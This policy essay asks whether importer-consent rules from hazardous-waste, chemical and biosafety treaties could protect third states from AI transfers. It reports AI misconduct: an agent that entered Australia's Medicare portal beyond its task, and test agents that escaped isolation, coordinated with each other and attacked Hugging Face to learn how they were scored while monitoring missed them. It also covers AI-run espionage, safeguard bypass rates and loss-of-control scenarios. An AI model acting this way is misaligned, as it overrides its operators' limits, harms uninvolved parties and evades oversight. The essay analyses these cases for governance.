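# Importer consent and AI risks borne by third states

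## What is importer consent, and whom does it protect?

Importer consent is a rule of international environmental law under which a hazardous shipment may go from one country to another only if the receiving country's government has agreed to take it. Three treaties contain the rule. The Basel Convention of 1989 applies it to hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 to dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 to living organisms modified with biotechnology. Lawyers usually call it "prior informed consent" or, for modified organisms, "advance informed agreement".

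Suppose that a company in state A offers a powerful AI system to the government of state B. Officials in B study the safety tests, decide that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and sign. State C has no part in the deal, but an accident with the system or an attack using it could harm people there. A is the exporting state, B is the importing state, and C is a third state, meaning one that is neither exporter nor importer in a given transfer but may suffer from it. If governments controlled AI the way they control toxic waste, the company would need B's consent before it could deliver the system.

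None of the three treaties covers AI, so this section examines how they handle the hazards they do cover, including whom the exporter must tell, whose environment the experts assess, and which governments can refuse.

### Shipments without warning

The rule began with complaints from importing countries. Trade in chemicals had grown dramatically, and countries without the means to monitor imports were especially vulnerable, according to the introduction to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2015). Two United Nations bodies first tried voluntary measures. The Food and Agriculture Organization issued a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, the UN Environment Programme issued guidelines on exchanging information about chemicals in 1987, and the two jointly introduced a consent procedure in 1989.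 Officials at the 1992 Rio Summit called for a binding version by 2000. The result was the Rotterdam Convention, which entered into force in 2004.

Waste caused a more bitter dispute. Lebanon banned all imports of toxic waste in 1988. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* records Lebanon's declaration, made when it signed the convention, that it would never permit the burial of waste that had entered its territory illegally. Many delegates at the 1989 conference wanted more than a right to refuse. According to *Country Status* (2026), published by the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the waste trade, they tried to add a ban on exports from rich countries to developing ones, but the United States and some other developed states repeatedly blocked it. The African Group walked out without signing and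 later produced its own treaty, the Bamako Convention, which prohibits the import of hazardous waste into Africa. Importer consent was thus the weaker of the two remedies proposed, and both were meant to protect the country receiving the waste.

### Basel: a decision on each shipment

Article 6 of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (consolidated text on the United Nations treaty portal InforMEA, 2025) requires the exporting state to notify the other "states concerned" in writing, or to make the waste's producer or exporter do so. The notification must state clearly how the movement would affect human health and the environment. The importing state replies in writing and may consent, consent with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. The exporting state may not let the shipment start until it has written confirmation that the importing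 state has consented. It also needs confirmation that the exporter has a contract with the disposer, the firm that will treat or bury the waste, and that the contract specifies environmentally sound management.

An importing state can also prohibit a kind of waste entirely. Once it informs the other parties, they must stop their exporters from sending any. One consent can cover up to 12 months of shipments if the same waste goes regularly to the same disposer through the same customs offices. If an exporter obtains consent by fraud, the shipment is illegal traffic, and the exporting state must ensure that the waste goes back, normally within 30 days. A legal shipment must also go back if the disposer cannot complete the contract and nobody finds another sound way to dispose of the waste.

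Whether a state can refuse a shipment depends on whether it is one of the "states concerned". Article 2 limits these to the exporting state, the importing state and any transit state, meaning a state through which the shipment passes. Suppose a truckload of waste solvent leaves state A, crosses state T and ends in a landfill in state B, beside a river that flows into state C. T receives the notification and can refuse passage. C is not notified and cannot refuse the shipment, although a leak from the landfill would end up in its drinking water.

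T's position is fairly strong if it is a party to the convention. It has 60 days to answer, and the truck may not set off without T's written consent. T may waive this requirement in advance, in which case the exporting state may proceed if T does not answer within 60 days. A transit state outside the convention receives the notification but has no such veto.

Even the transit state's rights are disputed at sea, because Article 4 preserves ships' freedoms of navigation under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection records declarations by Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom that a ship merely passing along a coast with hazardous waste does not need to notify the coastal state or obtain its consent. Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela instead made declarations stressing their rights over their coastal waters, and Italy objected to those. On Germany's reading, a country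 that would have to clean its beaches after a spill is in the same position as C.

The convention has 191 parties. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it. Amendments on electronic waste took effect in January 2025. Among other changes, they revised Annex II, which lists wastes that go through the consent procedure but are not classed as hazardous. A larger change, the Ban Amendment, came into force in 2019. It forbids developed countries that accept it from sending hazardous waste to developing ones, even if the importer consents. The Basel Action Network counted 104 ratifications of the Ban Amendment in April 2026.

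### Rotterdam: a standing answer for each chemical

Under the Rotterdam Convention, the importing state decides once about importing a chemical, and exporters everywhere must then respect that decision. The process starts when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical at home and reports the measure to the convention's secretariat within 90 days. Once governments in at least two of the convention's regions have reported the same chemical, an expert committee reviews their reasons, and the conference of the parties decides by consensus whether to list it in Annex III. Developing countries can also propose listing a pesticide formulation that is causing problems where it is used.

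After a listing, every party receives a guidance document and has nine months to tell the secretariat whether it will allow future imports, refuse them, or allow them under stated conditions. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months. Exporting states then have up to six months to make their exporters comply. A country that refuses imports must refuse them from every source and must also stop domestic production for domestic use, so it cannot use the procedure to shelter its own industry.

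A country that doesn't respond is less protected under the Rotterdam Convention than under the Basel Convention. If an importing state fails to answer, exporters may still ship a chemical that it has registered, or one that it has used or imported before and not prohibited. Otherwise they need its explicit consent, but this requirement lapses after one year. If the exporting state has banned a chemical at home but the chemical is not yet on the international list, the exporting state only has to send a notice before the first shipment and then once a year. The importing state acknowledges the notice, but the shipment can proceed without its consent. The International Trade Centre's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals*, a summary for exporters and officials, describes the aim as making importers aware of the danger, not banning the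 products.

Annex II directs the committee to conditions in the country that took the original measure. That country's risk evaluation must concern the conditions prevailing there, and the committee considers whether the measure reduced the risk there and whether the reasons for it apply only in a limited area. The importing state then decides for its own territory. No stage of this process requires an estimate of how the importing state's use of a pesticide will affect a third state. Annex II also provides that intentional misuse alone is not an adequate reason to list a chemical. A similar clause in an AI treaty would leave out much of the danger from AI, since much of that danger comes from potential malicious use.

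T loses its veto here as well. The Rotterdam Convention's definitions of export and import exclude "mere transit operations", and a country that needs information about listed chemicals crossing its territory can only report that need to the secretariat, which tells the other parties. The newest additions to the list, according to the *Text of the Convention*, are the pesticide carbosulfan and certain concentrated formulations of another pesticide, fenthion, both added in 2025. These additions did not change the procedure.

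### Cartagena: a decision before the first release

The Cartagena Protocol deals with hazards that can reproduce. Its full consent procedure applies before the first intentional shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the importing state's environment, such as seed for planting. Modified grain for food, animal feed or processing follows a lighter procedure. Organisms in transit or bound for a closed laboratory are exempt from the full procedure.

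Articles 7 to 10 of the *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) require the exporting state, or the exporter on its orders, to notify the importing state in writing. The notification describes the organism and the modification, includes an existing risk assessment, and discloses whether the exporting state has banned the organism and why. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and say whether the exporter must wait for written consent. If so, the decision is due within 270 days of receipt of the notification. The importing state may approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline, and it must give reasons unless it consents without conditions. A missed deadline does not count as consent. The importing state may change its decision at any time in light of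 new scientific information.

Under Article 15, the importing state must ensure that a risk assessment precedes its decision, though it may require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. Following Annex III, assessors identify what is new about the organism, judge how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, combine these into an estimate of overall risk, and recommend whether that risk is acceptable or manageable. They do all this for the "likely potential receiving environment".

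That phrase mentions no border, so an assessor who expects modified fish to swim downstream could reasonably count the neighbor's stretch of river as part of the receiving environment. The notification must also describe the habitats where the organism may persist or proliferate. But the provisions on acting on the findings are territorial. Article 16 requires the importing state to impose measures as far as necessary to prevent harm "within the territory of the Party of import". Article 10, which allows a government to act on incomplete science, also refers to uncertainty about effects in the importing state. So an assessment for B may identify a danger to C, but B's duty to act on it stops at B's border, and B alone makes the decision in any case.

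The protocol had 173 parties in April 2026, according to the Centre for International Law. The International Trade Centre's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* explains that the protocol gives a member state legal grounds for refusing imports, so that nobody uses its territory for breeding experiments without its consent.

### What a third state can rely on

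C has some protection, and under Basel the best of it comes from duties that bind the exporting state regardless of what the importing state has signed. Article 4 forbids a party to allow an export if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound manner. The exporting party must also require sound management "in the State of import or elsewhere". The state that produced the waste may not, under any circumstances, pass this responsibility on to the importing state or a transit state. The InforMEA text defines environmentally sound management as taking all practicable steps to protect human health and the environment from the waste, without specifying whose health or environment.

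In the example of the landfill by the river, these provisions protect C considerably. If officials in A have reason to believe that the site leaks, they must stop the truck even though B has consented, and even if the leak would harm people in C but nobody in B. This is the closest any of the three treaties comes to treating the importer's consent as necessary but not sufficient.

A judges whether its own export is prohibited. It wants to be rid of the solvent, its exporter has a contract to fulfill, and the prohibition depends on what A has reason to believe, so its officials have little incentive to inquire. C has no procedure for making them do so. As a party to the convention, C may request that copies of the notification and the reply go to the secretariat if it thinks its environment may be affected. If an accident during transport or disposal is likely to endanger C, the other parties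 must see that it is informed immediately. These provisions inform C but don't give it a say in whether the shipment goes ahead. C can't count on a court either. A few states, including the Netherlands and Norway, have accepted binding settlement of disputes in advance, but Algeria has declared that every case needs the agreement of all the parties to the dispute.

Rules on compensation have progressed no further. The parties to the Basel Convention adopted a protocol on liability in 1999, but according to SPREP, the environment program of the Pacific island states, it has 12 of the 20 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

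Cartagena addresses risks to third states through duties on the state where the organism gets loose. Suppose B approves a modified oilseed and plants it near its border with C. If a company then sells the seed to C, that is a new import and needs C's consent. If wind carries the pollen into C, the protocol treats this as an "unintentional transboundary movement", which has no consent procedure. Article 16 obliges every party to take appropriate measures to prevent such movements, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before the first release.

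Article 17 applies once prevention has failed. As soon as a state knows of a release under its jurisdiction that may lead an organism to cross a border and is likely to have significant adverse effects there, it must notify the states that are or may be affected. The notice should give the estimated quantity of the organism and its relevant traits, the date and circumstances of the release, the possible harm, any known ways of managing the risk, and a contact for further information. The state must also consult those countries immediately so that they can work out a response and take emergency measures. The article also covers movements to countries that never joined the protocol, so they too should get a warning.

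Article 17 is the only provision in the three procedures that requires a state to consult third states about harm that may reach them, and that consultation is about how to respond to a release that has already happened. C can use it to prepare, but not to keep the seed out of B's soil or to have a say in the assessment on which B relied. The duty also depends on what B knows, and a government that monitors its fields poorly will learn of a release late.

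### Harm where the hazard arrives

The procedures fit together if one assumes that the harm from a hazard falls mainly in the country that takes delivery of it. On that assumption it makes sense to leave the decision to the importing state. Its government knows the soil, the hospitals and the competence of the inspectors better than any foreign official does, and its own population will pay for a mistake. Refusal then protects nearly everyone at risk. Consent, if the government takes its people's interests seriously, means that those who bear the risk have judged it worth bearing. (That condition does not always hold, and the treaties do only a little about it: Cartagena, for example, obliges parties to consult the public about modified organisms, in accordance with their own laws.)

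The drafters may not have assumed that all harm stays local. They may have known that poisons and seeds travel, and left third states out because a wider veto would have been unworkable. An exporter can list the countries on a truck's route, but not every country that might one day lie downwind. The provisions on accidents and unintentional movements partly support this reading, since they would be pointless if all harm stayed local. But the treaties treat harm to third states as an accident that happens when disposal or containment goes wrong, and the remedy is a warning. The drafters' working assumption was that if a transfer goes as planned, the risk stays with the state that agreed to it.

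In much of the trade that the treaties were written to control, the harm falls mainly on the importing country. A badly lined landfill poisons the nearest wells first. A highly toxic pesticide mostly injures the people who spray it and those who live beside the field. Modified crops also stay largely where farmers sow them, and governments have mostly applied the biosafety rules to crops and farm commodities over the past three decades, according to *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review from the chemical company BASF. The review also notes that modified fish and insects have lately begun to attract more attention.

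The assumption that harm stays within the importing state is less true of some chemicals on the Rotterdam Convention's own list. DDT, polychlorinated biphenyls and mercury compounds are all subject to the importing state's decision, yet they can travel far from where they are used. Governments have since dealt with them in separate treaties, the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, which do not leave everything to the importer. The assumption fails altogether for a product that crosses borders when it works as intended. A gene drive, an engineered bias in inheritance that spreads a trait through a wild population, can do this. Yet *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* (Thizy, Coche and colleagues, 2020) points out that under the Cartagena Protocol, whoever wants to release one applies to a national authority.

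## How can an AI system supplied to one state endanger others?

Waste can reach a third state if a landfill leaks, and modified seed can reach one if the wind carries it. An AI system supplied to state B can harm state C without any such accident, because anyone in state B with an internet connection can already reach computers in state C. Whether anyone can intervene once the system is causing harm depends heavily on how the company in state A supplied it.

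### Weights and hosted access

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The company in A can give B the weights, and B then runs the model itself. Or it can offer hosted access, where it keeps the weights and people in B send requests to a copy on the company's machines.

Hosted access leaves most of the control with the provider. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, a provider can inspect requests, filter answers, log unusual activity and shut the system down while its model is running. It can also repair a flaw for every user at once. The provider can choose its customers and later withdraw their access. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, considered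 its Claude Mythos Preview too risky for public release but extended access to about 150 more organizations in 15 countries, including the Australian government, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary on the website of an Australian member of parliament. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control order, iTnews reported.

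B's government has less control under this arrangement. It can block the service at home and set rules for its own officials, but it can't keep the system running if the provider, or A's government, wants it shut off.

If B receives the model's weights instead, it can run the model without A's knowledge, keep sensitive data on its own machines and adapt the model to its own languages. The company in A can no longer see what users do or make anyone install an update. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The company also can't recall the weights. A duty to take back illegal shipments, like the one in the Basel Convention, would achieve little because B could keep a copy of any weights it returned.

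Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. A rule based on importer consent is hard to apply to these releases because the developer has no particular importing state to ask. In late 2025, published models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). So even a strict consent rule for private transfers would leave a great deal of AI capability uncovered.

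### Misuse from inside the importing state

The simplest way for the system to harm C is for someone in B to use it against people in C. That person needs access to the model, a way around its safeguards, and a target in C. The importing government may know nothing about the attack, or may be responsible for it.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty targets worldwide, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It concluded with high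 confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

If Anthropic is right about who did it, the case is awkward for importer consent in particular. A consent rule gives the decision to the importing government and leaves its police to deal with misuse afterwards. Neither helps C when that government is sponsoring the attack. (The attackers here used accounts on a commercial product, so no government had to approve a transfer.)

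Anthropic could interrupt the campaign because it hosted the model. Over ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. If the attackers had been running their own copy of the weights, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close or records to search, and the targets would have had to rely on their own defenses and on whatever the police in the attackers' country chose to do.

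Anthropic's account is strong evidence that people can use a supplied system against targets in many countries at once. It is weaker evidence about scale, because Anthropic supplied the product the attackers used and sees only how people use its own models. The model also made mistakes, such as presenting public information as secret, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also argues that the same abilities help defenders, while Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Safeguards improved during 2025, but Bengio reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time given ten attempts.

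A biological attack would be worse for C, since an outbreak that starts in B can spread abroad even if nobody meant it to. The evidence for this risk is weaker, however. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold novices back. Specialized biology software raises the same concern and has fewer protections. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's commentary on the assessment, reports that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that most of those are fully open source, and that only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

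### Theft and onward transfer

B's government may mean no harm but guard the weights badly. A thief or a disloyal employee could copy them and sell them to a group in state D, and that group could remove the safeguards and use the model against people in C. B might also pass the weights on openly to an ally or a favored company. If importer consent covered AI, D's government could refuse an official transfer to D, but C's government could not. A thief would not seek consent from either government.

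Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Theft is still a concern because the weights are attractive to thieves and some companies protect them poorly. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, some developers have made no public commitments on security, and intruders have broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Companies could make some of the necessary improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. Each importing state that stores its own copy of the weights adds another place to defend, and a thief can target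 the least protected one.

A's best chance to prevent this comes before delivery, when the company can insist on hosted access or A's government can make good security a condition of the export. After delivery, prevention depends mostly on B. Customs officers can do little, because there is usually no physical shipment to inspect. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that AI models almost always move as intangible transfers, which export authorities can hardly see, so the authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers may not realize that they are exporters. Export controls also generally exempt software and information already in the public domain, so they rarely apply to published weights.

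Once copies of a model are circulating, websites that host them can take them down. This makes the model harder for casual users to get, but a determined group will find or keep a copy. Developers can also mark the weights so that investigators can trace a leaked model to its origin, although nobody has yet found a way to make the marks reliably survive later changes to the model.

If open models trail the leaders by less than a year, a thief gains a lead of only some months over what anyone can download, so theft may matter less than it seems. Policy researchers make a related argument about open releases when they ask about "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what existing models already make possible. The argument is fair for any single theft or release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate into a large increase in total risk even if each looked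 acceptable. A lead of some months also matters if defenders in C need that time to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on computers with limited human supervision. It can harm C even if everyone in B behaves well. For example, an operator in B might give the agent a legitimate task and a network connection, and the agent might then enter a computer belonging to someone in C without the operator's approval.

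Something close to this happened to Australia. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task gained access to public and non-public data through a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

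Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach only in September, when a foreign company came forward. Under the Cartagena Protocol, another government would have had to warn it about an escaped organism. OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the agent's access had broken any Australian law. The government now plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. The rules would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, which gives the government some leverage over OpenAI but none over a company with no interest in the Australian market.

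A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. Agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

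The people best placed to stop the agents did not know they were attacking Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that the company has since acknowledged early signals that could have prompted a faster response.

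Neither incident involved an importer's consent. Australia never agreed to receive the agent that entered its portal. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no supply for anyone to approve. The incidents show how far an agent can reach, in the Australian case across a border, but they are not evidence that a consent rule failed. They also show that a consent rule, which governs transfers, would not apply when a company endangers people in other countries with a system it is still testing at home.

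It's harder to say what they imply for a system that A has supplied to B. The models in the July test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so a commercial agent might have behaved better. But OpenAI built these models and had full access to their records, and it still took a week to notice. A ministry or a hospital in B would probably know much less about its agent. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises operators to monitor agents continuously, isolate them from other systems, keep thorough logs, and give agents more autonomy only as confidence grows. The provider can also monitor an agent that it hosts, but if the operator in B has the weights, C depends on that operator and on C's own security.

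There is good evidence that agents gain unauthorized access to computer systems, and it no longer comes from a single company. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had done so in three incidents involving real systems, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity and did not check the company's own report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. But the basic facts are not in dispute. Nobody has yet documented an agent doing grave damage in a third state after another government had agreed to import it.

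### Pressure on rivals

The system could endanger C even if it never left B and worked perfectly. Suppose it makes B's armed forces and companies much more capable. B's rival, state D, fears falling behind and rushes its own systems into use with less testing. One of them fails, or someone misuses it, and people in C are among those hurt.

Part of this chain is well supported. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks, and BISI describes the same trade-off between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. This pressure is also international. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article on states' legal duties to regulate AI, that the arrival of strong Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba intensified an already fierce competition with American companies.

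However, these observations are about developers racing one another, and they don't show that selling a finished system to one government leads another to cut its testing. That link would be hard to prove, since there are many reasons to hurry and D would have little reason to announce this one. A sale could even slow the race, because a government that can buy access to a good system has less need to rush to build its own. Refusing to supply it might do more to speed up the race. There is less direct evidence for this risk than for the other ways a transfer could harm a third state.

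The danger that D will rush its own system into service in response to B's is also the hardest to interrupt. Once D has done so, neither closing B's accounts nor better securing B's copy affects D's system. D could decide to keep its testing standards, or the rivals could agree on a common minimum, but each would want to know that the others were complying. The choice between weights and hosted access matters little here, because B's new capability alarms D whoever runs the machines.

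### How bad could it get?

The cross-border harm in these cases has been modest so far. If C expected nothing worse, it might settle for prompt warnings and compensation. The strength of C's claim to a say in the transfer depends partly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that.

Nobody seriously disputes that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The sharpest disagreement is about what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for this to happen, the systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find such outcomes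 implausible because they expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The assessment gave the skeptics good support when it came out in February 2026. It found that AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not sustain the independent operation that loss of control would require. That finding was soon out of date, as METR (2026) reported by June that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the argument from monitoring, since hundreds of agents took part before anyone at OpenAI noticed. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

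But the attack was far less severe than the catastrophe that the skeptics doubt. It subsided within days as the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and isolation. It would be much harder for AI systems to survive a determined effort to shut them down, and the February assessment found only limited laboratory demonstrations of this.

Nobody can reliably say how likely the worst outcomes are. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey, which predates most of the events described here, shows how worried researchers were and does not measure the risk. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, and that most experts who warn of an existential threat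 do not claim that it is likely. They argue that even a small or unknown chance of so large a harm deserves action. Because serious researchers disagree about whether the worst outcomes are plausible, a government in B that wants the system and a government in C that fears it can each find experts who support its position.

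## Why would a government accept a system that is too risky for the world?

B and C can disagree about an import even if they accept the same estimate of the risk. B's government receives the benefits and answers to its own voters, so it has good reason to weigh those benefits against the danger to people in B, but much less reason to count the danger to everyone else. Economists call that uncounted danger an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a bargain.

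### The importer's calculation

Let p be the chance of a global catastrophe that the import adds to whatever chance existed before, and let L be the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens. A government that counts only its own people agrees to the import if

*benefit to the importer > p × L(own people)*

The world as a whole gains only if

*benefits to everyone > p × L(everyone)*

Suppose B has 10 million people and expects the system to be worth $20 billion to them after paying for it. The import adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. Officials value each life at $5 million, much as regulators do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The death of everyone in B would then be a loss of $50 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $5 billion. B therefore expects a net gain of $15 billion, so it agrees. For the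 world's 8 billion people, the expected loss is $4 trillion, which is 200 times the $20 billion benefit to B.

The import exposes everyone alive to a risk valued at a loss of $500, which is one ten-thousandth of $5 million. People in B get $2,000 each in return, while people in C get nothing. B's officials could accept this without being corrupt or careless, and a voter in B who checked their arithmetic would have no complaint.

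If B stands to gain $20 billion, it should accept any added risk up to 1 in 2,500, and it will refuse a higher risk for its own sake. If nobody outside B benefits, the world should accept no more than 1 in 2 million. B's consent is therefore a poor guide to the world's interest when the risk falls between those two figures.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the model, and pausing is in each state's own interest if losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. At the same level of risk, B would also refuse the system, because its expected loss of $7.5 trillion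 far exceeds the $20 billion benefit. So a selfish but well-informed importer would turn away the most dangerous systems.

A government may accept such a system because it is not well-informed about the risk. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the risk they perceive. If optimistic experts persuade importing state B that the risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 100, B will agree to an import that it should have refused even if it considered only its own interests.

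The example is greatly simplified, and its 1 in 10,000 risk is only an illustration. The prices it puts on lives come from decisions about small, local risks and are poorly suited to human extinction. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the loss larger. But the deal would still be bad for the world if the catastrophe were milder. If it killed 1 percent of people everywhere, the expected loss would be $50 million for B and $40 billion for the world, still twice the benefit.

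The example also simplifies the benefits. It assumes that nobody outside B gains anything, which probably understates the world's gain. But it counts all of B's $20 billion as a gain to the world, which overstates the total if some of it comes at other countries' expense. If B is partly buying a military advantage over its rival D, for instance, D's loss cancels that part of B's gain.

### Adding the exporter

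The transfer also needs an exporter. Suppose that A has 340 million people, about as many as the United States, and that its government takes all of them into account.

| Whose losses are counted | People | Expected loss if p is 1 in 10,000 | Expected loss if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing state B | 10 million | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Exporting state A | 340 million | $170 billion | $1.7 billion |
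| Everyone | 8 billion | $4 trillion | $40 billion |

If the risk is 1 in 10,000, A should stop the sale that B has approved, because no company would make $170 billion by supplying a country of 10 million. A large exporting state's concern for its own people can therefore protect C better than the importer's consent does.

At a risk of 1 in a million, that protection fails. Suppose B gains $20 billion and A's company makes a profit of $2 billion. Each government correctly concludes that its own country is better off, yet the world's expected loss is nearly twice their combined benefit. A and B together contain about 4 percent of the world's people, so even if both governments fully count the expected loss to their own citizens, they can still ignore more than 95 percent of the total.

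The company has even less reason to hold back, because it can't lose more money than it has. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of about $97 million. If the directors of such a company considered only their shareholders' money, they would accept the contract for any profit above that amount, and A's government would be the only obstacle.

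*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the same gap in a model of two developers racing to build human-level AI. Each developer counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, while a planner concerned with the welfare of both would count both losses. In the model, a developer that thinks its rival is less careful has more reason to deploy first as its fear of catastrophe grows. By similar reasoning, A might approve a sale that worries it because it expects a rival exporter to supply something worse.

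### One yes is enough

A company that B turns away can try another government. Suppose 100 governments consider the system independently and each has only a 5 percent chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 99.4 percent.

A leaking landfill mainly harms the country that accepted it, but a system that endangers everyone also exposes the 99 countries that refused.

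The calculation assumes that the governments decide independently. If they all relied on the same safety report, they would tend to agree or refuse together, and in the extreme case the chance that at least one accepts would fall to 5 percent. Real governments share some evidence and advisers, so the actual chance lies between 5 percent and the calculated figure. But an exporter can raise that chance by starting with the most interested government and offering better terms after each refusal.

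*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects them all. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

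The people in their model are not selfish. Each wants to act only if the action is good for everyone, but none knows its true value, so each relies on an estimate that contains a random error. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a probability q of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

*1 − (1 − q)^N*

The calculation above uses a q of 5 percent and an N of 100. The group will act too often even if as many people are too pessimistic as too optimistic, because the most optimistic person decides. If the harm is as large as a typical error, a group of four has about a 50 percent chance of acting by mistake.

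The curse therefore adds to the externality. Even if every importing government cared about the whole world, the one that most underestimated the danger would tend to accept the system. If governments also ignore losses abroad, more of them will say yes, and they will do so at higher levels of risk. Bostrom and colleagues add that leaving such decisions to national laws merely moves the problem up a level, because the country that judges the action most favorably is the most likely to allow it. Importer consent leaves the decision to national governments in just this way. (Requiring every state's agreement would reverse the problem, since the most pessimistic government would then decide.)

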